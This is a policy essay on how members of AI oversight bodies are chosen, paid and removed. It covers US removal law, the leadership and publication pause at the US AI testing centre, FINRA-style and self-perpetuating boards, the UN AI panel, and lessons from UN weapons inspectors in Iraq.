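Safeguards should increase with an oversight body's powers, but American constitutional law now gives members of more powerful bodies less protection from dismissal. If Congress created a commission that could refuse licences, write binding rules or sue developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The same would be true of the officials who license auditors under the FRONTIER AI Act. Members of a commission that only tested models would have a better claim to protection, because the Court associated executive power with carrying out the law "against private parties". Their protection would still be uncertain, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power and overruled whatever might be left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

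A single director who works under the commerce secretary might be an inferior officer. Before *Slaughter*, the Court accepted limits on dismissing inferior officers with narrow duties and no policymaking role. It is unclear whether those limits survive.

Congress can still make it harder for a president to use an agency as he likes. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate confirmation for more posts, quorum rules (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes. For example, if a five-member board needed four votes to license a frontier model, three members from the president's party could not approve a political ally's model by themselves.

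The president could respond by dismissing the two minority members and leaving their seats empty. The remaining three could not reach the four votes needed to act. If Congress required the board's approval before release, developers could launch no new models. If it let them launch unless the board voted to stop them, they could launch any model, which a president who wants no regulation would welcome. A supermajority rule therefore protects the public from a lenient president only when the law requires approval in advance.

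Congress could also regulate what the agency does with its findings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A statute could require an AI testing body to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time, with any dangerous details in a classified annex. The president could still dismiss the director, but an order to keep the summary secret would break the law.

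The two rulings concern the president's powers under the federal constitution. They do not stop a state from protecting its own officials, such as those who will designate AI auditors in California. They also do not rule out bodies outside government, including a proposed industry-funded one, though these risk material capture by the companies.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026

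The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the department, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out its duties and that neither officials nor companies have to listen to its staff. CAISSI has no board, so the choice of director matters a great deal.

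In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He left within days, after officials asked him to resign because the White House had realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to the company.

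The department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a story for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In both accounts the department picked Burns and then dropped him, but they differ on whether he had started and who made the decision. The department gave no reason. If the White House did learn of his Anthropic job only after his selection, the vetting was poor, because the job was on his LinkedIn profile.

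The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, a federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

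Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. An official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*), but in April the department had announced him simply as "the next Director". NDTV reported that the department gave no reason for his departure. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had forced out both men and asked for the justification. In October Fall joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

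Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of the AI centre. The Senate had confirmed him for his NIST post on 18 May, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). Senators therefore never considered whether he should run the centre. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the Associated Press reported that Raman was still acting director, in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

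Raman may have less authority than his title suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men, Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

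Some people welcomed the change because being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It had lacked influence before. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, the centre seems to have done its own testing, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders drove. But being closer to the president also means that the first people to receive the centre's test results are those with the most reason to want a particular answer.

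### The order to stop publishing

The White House also controlled the centre by giving it instructions. In June 2026 officials including Cairncross told it to pause public reports on its model evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

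An objection also came from the president's own party. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the classified work but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because outside researchers and companies used it.

The pause was partial. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Khanna cited in his letter. But he complained that the centre no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, even though the administration had told the centre in its AI plan to study this.

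Both of these evaluations concern foreign models. If the centre publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps those of American models secret, the public learns less about the models it uses most. Security is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model failed a test, particularly once the developer has fixed the problem. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have little chance of discovering an alteration when results stay secret.

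### Whether removing Burns was a safeguard

Burns had a conflict of interest. He would have led the testing of models built by Anthropic, the company he had just left, where he had friends and may have held shares. Among the FDA's drug advisers, members tied only to the company under review were the most likely to favour it. Someone who wanted to keep Anthropic's influence out of the centre could reasonably have objected to him.

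But the government did not object to industry ties in general. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of the accounts mentions this as an objection. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, kept his job although he had once led alignment research on OpenAI's models. His case is milder because he left OpenAI years before he joined the government, but no published rule defines which ties disqualify someone. The Commerce Department didn't say that it had asked Burns to sell shares or to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, the usual remedies for a conflict of interest. It may have preferred Fall's long experience of managing government research, though that would not explain why it chose Burns first.

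On the public evidence, political control is the better explanation. The removal did cut one company's tie to the centre, but it happened because that company had fallen out with the government. The removal doesn't prove political capture, since too few of the centre's decisions are public to tell whether they have shifted. It may still have affected the candidate pool, because an expert at any frontier company now has to consider whether their employer might fall out with the president after they are offered the job and before they start.

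A general rule would have dealt with the conflict without punishing a particular company. It could bar anyone who has worked for a frontier developer in the past two years from directing the centre, much as cooling-off rules restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving office. That would have excluded Burns and many of the most knowledgeable candidates. A milder rule would let such people serve if they sold their shares and handed decisions about their former employer to a deputy, but a director who could not deal with Anthropic would miss a large part of the centre's work. Either rule would be most useful if the government published it before choosing a director, so that outsiders could check whether the government applied the same standard to every company.

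## Boards with industry seats and boards that choose their own successors

A government can also let others choose the overseers. In a self-regulatory organisation, the industry pays for the regulator and fills some seats on its board, while a government agency supervises it. Other boards choose their own new members, so neither ministers nor companies have a formal role in the choice. The regulator of American brokerage firms combines the two methods, and in July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed it as a model for overseeing frontier AI.

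### How FINRA fills its board

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Such organisations can investigate their members, fine them and shut them out of the market, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out. FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for "public" governors, ten for industry governors and one for its chief executive. Governors serve three-year terms, and no more than two in a row.

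Brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors on FINRA's board. Small firms choose three, large firms three and mid-size firms one, which stops the large firms from taking every industry seat. A nominating committee proposes candidates, but others can get onto the ballot by petition. Under FINRA's *Election of Governors*, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from the committee's nominees.

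At FINRA, the industry helps to choose the public governors who are supposed to balance it. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public governors than industry governors, but because the chief executive also has a seat, the public governors hold exactly half the seats. If one of them sides with the industry, the industry has 11 votes against 10, and the chief executive can at most produce a tie by voting with the remaining public governors. The board also elects its own chair, who has no special power beyond running meetings. The current chair is Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial (FINRA, 2026).

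### Public governors from the industry

FINRA's by-laws bar public governors from having a "material business relationship" with a broker, but don't define the phrase. Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review* (2017) that this let people who thought like the industry into public seats. They wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so they had an interest in a stricter regulator, but their main example is easy to check. William Heyman, who then chaired the board from a public seat, had joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he had the same employer throughout. He was also a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm.

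Today's public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a former technology chief of Morgan Stanley. Others are former regulators, including two who ran the SEC's trading division. One is the top lawyer at the Texas teachers' pension fund. FINRA lists nobody from an investor-protection group. The public governors understand brokerage far better than most outsiders, and those who have retired have less to gain from pleasing a firm. The greater danger is informational capture, since someone who spent thirty years at a bank may see its practices as normal.

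When FINRA was created in 2007, Massachusetts's securities regulator proposed that investor advocates, such as the Consumer Federation of America, choose its public governors. The board kept the power to choose them, and for years the SEC hardly checked how the board used it. In a 2012 report cited by Stoltmann and Edwards, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance. The SEC had checked that the board had the right mix of seats, but not whether its members had conflicts of interest.

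The clearest failure came before public members had a majority. In the 1990s, academics discovered that brokers had colluded to widen the gap between buying and selling prices, at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor had known the facts for some time and done nothing. After the scandal, it agreed to give most board seats to people from outside the industry.

Critics still call FINRA lenient. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites a former enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. He also reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, while a consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. But the consultancy advises law firms that bring securities cases, and nobody has shown that a government agency would have treated the same brokers more strictly. More recently,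 FINRA has moved some firms from four-year to six-year examination cycles, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. Pressure from its members could explain this, but so could a government that favours deregulation.

### The proposal for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis called for a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would initially consult the developers when designing its tests, then learn to write secret tests of its own. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

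Hassabis thinks the body would need a large budget to attract top researchers and pay for computing power, so most of its money would come from the industry. The main gain in expertise comes from this funding, which could let the body come closer to matching the companies' salaries than a government agency can. Industry governors would also know about unreleased systems and could tell when a proposed test was already out of date.

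Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), most members would be independent, and they would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But he did not say in his essay who would choose them, how long they would serve or who could remove them. Without those rules, "independent" could mean as little as "public" did in Heyman's case. A Turing Award is evidence of scientific ability, but a winner may still own shares in an AI company.

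The heads of Microsoft and Block endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists the Republican senator Dave McCormick as a supporter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

The White House was working on a similar plan. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator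 Stalls*. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) described the idea as still under consideration. Later that month Trump posted that AI's only necessary guardrail was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". There have been no reports since then that he has signed the order.

### Objections to industry money and to a government supervisor

The most detailed criticism came in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI officials and a technology-policy expert at the Council on Foreign Relations. They accept that a body like FINRA could work but object to companies funding their own evaluators. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

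The comparison best fits the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. A bond issuer could take its business to another rating agency, and a developer that disliked its results could stop submitting models or paying. If the law later made the fees and tests compulsory, a single developer would lose this leverage. Developers could still act together, for example by lobbying for a smaller budget.

Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a majority of public members solves the problem. They warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board focuses less on the public's priorities. This could happen quickly in AI. A professor with no industry ties might join the board, accept a developer's research grant in the second year and start a company that uses the developer's models in the third. The appointer would need to review members' declarations of interest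 every year and remove people who no longer qualified for a public seat.

They also object that tests of frontier models can produce findings that are themselves dangerous, which would make the body a target for spies. They add that allied governments would hesitate to accept the verdicts of an American body funded by American companies, and that independent members can examine only what developers let them see.

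They propose dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest organisations, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations, and allied governments and civil society would have reserved seats. Developers would sign multi-year agreements tying funding to model access, so that they could not quietly withdraw funding or access. This plan is better protected against material capture than Hassabis's, but it needs a donor or a legislature to pay for the standards, and they do not name one.

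Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about the government. He argues that after the *Slaughter* ruling, the president could dismiss the head of an AI agency at will. A self-regulatory body has the same problem, because its supervisor works for the president. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC has gradually taken over more of FINRA's decisions. A federal appeals court added to the SEC's control in 2024, when it held in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that blocked models might need similar review, which would expose it to political capture through its supervisor as well as material capture through its funding.

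Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would prefer an independent board that writes safety standards, with auditors to check whether developers meet them. His model is international accounting. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973 and ran it itself for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. A new board replaced it in 2001, with members who worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's accounting standards.

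The veto is the most useful part of this design for AI. No single government can fill the board with loyalists, and a president who controls the SEC controls only one of several regulators. But the accountants took almost thirty years to reach this design, and they reformed only because the SEC had something they wanted. AI developers would need a similar reason to give up control, such as access to a large market. Accountants also had long experience of what makes accounts good, whereas Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

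### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members choose the new ones. The best-known example in AI is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a check on Anthropic built into the company's own legal structure. According to Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority.

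Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors. They can agree most changes to the trust's rules with the company's board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the rules without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic did not give the figures in its announcement, which makes it hard to judge how secure the trustees are. The company is now preparing to list its shares, and a larger number of stockholders would probably find it harder to organise such a vote.

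Only one of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was primarily an AI researcher. The others ran think tanks, health charities or other non-profits. The trustees could seek advice and didn't have to test models themselves, but the ban on financial interests had clearly excluded many of the people who knew the technology best. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the government's AI institute.

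### How one outlook can persist

Letting a board choose its own successors stops a minister or a company from installing a friend, but it also removes the chance that a new appointer will correct an old mistake. Suppose a five-member board splits three to two between people who trust developers and people who don't, and each side always backs its own candidates. If a member of the majority leaves, the board ties two to two and must compromise, which produces another three-to-two split. If a member of the minority leaves, the majority wins the vote on a successor three to one and takes a fourth seat. The majority then has enough votes to fill every later vacancy, so the minority cannot recover.

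If all members are equally likely to leave, the chance that one side has gained permanent control is 40% after the first departure and 78% after the third. Real members are less predictable. One side can gain control without anyone acting in bad faith, because people tend to think that those who agree with them have good judgement.

Several of the first Anthropic trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that also influenced many of the company's early staff. This shared background could lead trustees to take catastrophic risks seriously but overlook other harms, or to trust executives who share their ideas. But trustees who choose their own successors do not always pick people like themselves. In 2025 the Anthropic trustees added Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington think tank on defence policy.

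Removal rules can strengthen the effect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body of five to seven members to judge whether AI developers have given adequate public answers about who can stop a dangerous system. Members would come from different fields, such as AI safety, public health and law, and no developer under judgement could have a seat. They would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. On a board of five, removal would take three of the four other members' votes, so two allies could protect a member however badly that member behaved. The proposal doesn't say who would choose new members. If the sitting members did, outsiders could correct the body only by ignoring it or refusing to fund it.

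The body's money would come from a levy on developers and investors, with no contributor paying more than a fifth of it. This cap limits the damage if one company withdraws, but several leaving together could still threaten the body's funding. The body would dissolve if no developer or investor had taken part after two years. This is a sensible way to end a useless body, but it also lets companies end one they dislike by all refusing to take part.

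Anthropic's one-year terms have the opposite weakness, because a majority of trustees can presumably drop a dissenter at the end of the year without having to give a reason.

### What happened when such boards had to act

OpenAI's non-profit board also chose its own members, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Gadinis takes this as proof that a charter alone cannot restrain a company. No appointer could legally overrule the directors, but they needed the staff and investors, many of whom stood to lose a lot of money. Some people thought the reversal corrected a bad decision that the board had barely explained. Even on that view, the correction came from people with a financial interest in the outcome, which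 is a poor safeguard for the public.

Anthropic's trustees have not faced a comparable public test. They have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but there has been no open dispute to show whether those directors would resist management.

Research on ordinary companies provides broader evidence on whether it matters who is in charge when directors join. Coles, Daniel and Naveen, in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), studied large American firms and measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, boards were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance and set higher pay for the role. This held even for directors who counted as independent under the usual rules. The closest parallel is a board whose members the company picked or helped to pick, as with Anthropic's first trustees.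 Existing trustees choose later ones, and there is much less evidence on how members chosen this way behave.

Competition is one possible remedy for a biased board. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wants the government to authorise several private bodies to certify developers, who would in return be protected from some lawsuits. One body's blind spot would then affect only part of the industry. But developers could choose the most lenient body, so the government would still have to watch for a race to the bottom, as Ball recognises.

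The accountants' veto would also help, but it can only block a bad candidate. If every nominee shares the board's outlook, the replacement will share it too. A self-perpetuating AI board could fill five of its seven seats itself and let outside groups fill the other two, as Massachusetts wanted for FINRA's public governors. The two outsiders would lose most votes, but they would see the evidence and could publish a dissent.

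## International nomination and secondment

Frontier AI models can spread across borders within hours of release, so governments have begun to assess them through joint bodies. No single appointer can fill an international body with allies, but every country wants some say in who sits on it. Governments supply people in three ways. Some experts serve in a personal capacity and speak only for themselves. Others sit as a state's nominee. Governments can also second staff, lending them temporarily and usually giving them a right to return. Outsiders can't tell from these legal categories who pays a member or who could end the member's career, and both can matter more for capture than legal status.

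### The UN's forty experts

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It cannot test models, demand documents or make rules, so it relies on persuasion and needs governments to trust its members.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

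The call for applications opened on 25 September 2025 and closed five weeks later. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 of the applicants. The FAQ gives the selection criteria, such as expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, but not how the reviewers scored applicants or how many they shortlisted.

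Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. As a compromise, the resolution asks for "due consideration" of state nominations without specifying how much weight that means. A government can therefore back a candidate who, once appointed, counts as serving in a personal capacity.

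The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. According to the Philippine Inquirer, she complained that the selection was not transparent and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

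The complaint about transparency is fair, since outsiders cannot tell how the panel's 40 members were chosen from 2,600 candidates. The fear of authoritarian control is harder to support, because China has two members, the same number as the United States, and the panel has no authority over AI.

Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine could not vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once. A single vote stops governments from blocking individual experts who have criticised them or their companies, but it also gives most of the power to whoever draws up the list.

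Other members besides Neznamov have ties to a state. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that Australia's member works for CSIRO, the national research agency, and that Japan's member chairs a government committee on AI strategy. The importance of such ties depends on how much a member would risk by contradicting the government, and an executive at a Russian state bank probably risks more than an Australian scientist. Nationality can also make state influence look stronger than it is, as with the Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

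### Who pays the UN's experts

The UN does not pay the members, according to its *Open Call for Candidates*, so most of them presumably live on the salary from their usual job. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce each employ one member. The EU's Scientific Panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider, but the UN only limits each company to two seats, so twenty companies could fill all 40. Four members are far from a majority, but the panel prefers consensus, so even a few can soften a passage about their employers.

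The panel's money also comes from outside the UN's regular budget. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues could not find the amounts given, any conditions attached or declarations of interests for individual members, but they stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September 2026 the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Ahmed reported on the panel's donors.

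Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish every member's declaration of interests and set up a standing committee that can tell members to sit out a discussion. They would also pool donations so that no government's money could be traced to a particular piece of work. Their co-author Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism comes from people who want the panel to succeed.

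The three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates now provide staff for the panel's secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN office approves the findings. But Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and shrinking donations. An official who expects to return to the ITU therefore has a reason to notice evidence that makes the ITU look useful. The panel's 40 members work part-time and mostly meet online, so the staff who prepare the papers could have a lot of influence.

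The members' terms all end on 11 February 2029, but the panel may not last that long in its present form. The General Assembly can decide the panel's future at a review that begins in 2027, the same year the next annual report comes out. Governments that dislike the report could use the review to change the panel itself, without having to remove any individual member.

### National nominees as advisers

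The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, gives governments a more open role. Independent experts write it, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, whom a panel of national nominees advises. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the 30 countries invited to Britain's 2023 AI summit can each nominate one person, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees also promote the findings at home.

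By July 2025 the page listed 31 nominees, about half of whom worked for their own government or one of its agencies. The United States sent a lawyer from the Commerce Department, Japan sent the chief technology officer of Sony, and Brazil, Chile, China and India sent academics. Each government decided for itself who counted as an expert. This is not a serious weakness, because the nominees do not write the report. Their job is partly to reveal what governments will object to, and officials may do that better than professors.

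Governments have more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for them to disown the result later, but it also lets them weaken inconvenient sentences. Oweke notes that the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an intermediate arrangement for the UN, in which a committee of experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Footnotes are a better way to handle political objections than a veto, because readers can see both the objection and the disputed sentence.

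Some experts serve on several of these bodies. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras is India's nominee to the safety report's panel and serves on the UN panel in a personal capacity, though his opinions are presumably the same in both roles. This overlap saves time, but three bodies with the same leading experts are less likely to correct one another's mistakes than three with different ones.

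### Why secondment divides loyalties

A seconded overseer takes daily instructions from the host organisation but depends on the home employer for promotion. If the home employer also pays the salary, it can end the secondment when the work becomes awkward. Managers at home see little of what the secondee does abroad, so an ambitious official may want to prove useful by passing information back to them.

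The return home is probably the strongest influence on seconded officials. Someone who goes abroad at 35 for two years and retires at 65 will spend 28 of those 30 years with the employer that lent them. That employer doesn't have to give orders, because the official can guess which findings would make the return unpleasant.

An organisation that pays to second an employee to an oversight body gets benefits such as early information, contacts and new skills for that employee. The host gets an expert it could not otherwise afford or find. A new AI inspectorate would find this offer hard to refuse because it would have to compete with company salaries.

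### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN tried both inspectors lent by governments and inspectors it employed directly in Iraq within little more than a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Ewen Buchanan, a Briton who joined UNSCOM in 1995, said in an interview for the Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that governments supplied the professional staff and kept paying them. He said the UN paid the secretaries and other support staff, and gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

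Buchanan got his job after UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement. He had already left the Foreign Office, but a former colleague there offered him the post with a British salary, so Britain both chose him and paid him.

The system was fast. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, records that the first team reached Iraq within two months. Governments lent equipment too, including German helicopters and American laboratory instruments. Over the next seven years the inspectors oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit to parts of its biological programme.

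In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, distinguishes two operations. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services, which were helping to hide the weapons. The Washington Post then reported, citing American officials, that technicians had installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had hidden antennas in it to pick up conversations between Iraqi commanders. This second operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, and UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it.

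The White House would not confirm the second operation, but a spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover weapons. Buchanan thought that people made too much of the spying and that it unfairly discredited thousands of honest inspectors. He was probably right about the inspectors, but a government needed only a few technicians to misuse the whole body, and it did so by lending equipment as much as by lending people.

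The harm went beyond the secrets, because UNSCOM's close ties to Washington also gave Iraq a respectable excuse for obstruction. Iraq had deceived the inspectors from the start and would have had reasons to obstruct even a fully independent body. But it protested that UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for hostile purposes, and for a time it banned American inspectors.

### What changed when the UN hired its own

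UN weapons inspections in Iraq stopped in December 1998. A review panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim then recommended that the UN use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, so the recommendation did not come only from Iraq's supporters.

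The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. Its organisational plan, published the following April (United Nations, 2000), put most staff on the UN payroll. They came under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC also kept a list of people it had trained and hired them as extra inspectors on short UN contracts when needed. It could accept experts paid by a government only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval.

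UNMOVIC's money came from Iraqi oil sales, so its chairman, unlike UNSCOM's first head, did not have to ask governments for donations. Governments also lost their control over who joined. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware". He added that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain when it hired a Briton (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 October 2002 vol 391 c35W*, 2002).

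The chairman, Hans Blix, changed how the body handled intelligence. In the Arms Control Association's June 2000 interview *Anticipating Inspections*, he explained that governments could send intelligence to one specialist officer but would get none in return. He said he would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. Inspectors could still tell a government what kind of information they needed, because otherwise the tips would have been useless.

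### The expertise UNMOVIC lost

About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by the time UNMOVIC started. Blix said that most of them left after the Baghdad operation collapsed at the end of 1998, so the change in employment rules did not cause most of the loss. But those who remained had to compete with outsiders for UN contracts. Some governments wanted a completely new staff. Blix refused, saying he needed both fresh minds and institutional memory.

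The American government thought UNMOVIC was worse than its predecessor. A briefing later released as the US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC* complained that the body lacked the expertise to judge whether Iraq was complying and that only one of its top leaders was American. The briefing predicted that having less American, British and European influence would make UNMOVIC more acceptable to other countries but less effective. It also warned that the United States might share less intelligence with it. Part of this is a complaint about lost influence, but the warning about intelligence was serious, because defectors and satellite pictures reached governments first and UNMOVIC could not solve that problem by hiring.

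UNMOVIC's record was better than the briefing predicted. In about four months of inspections before the March 2003 invasion, it established that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of dozens of them. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, nor did the American-led teams that searched after the invasion. A former nuclear inspector argues in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the US and British governments had ignored much of what the UN's inspectors were learning in Iraq.

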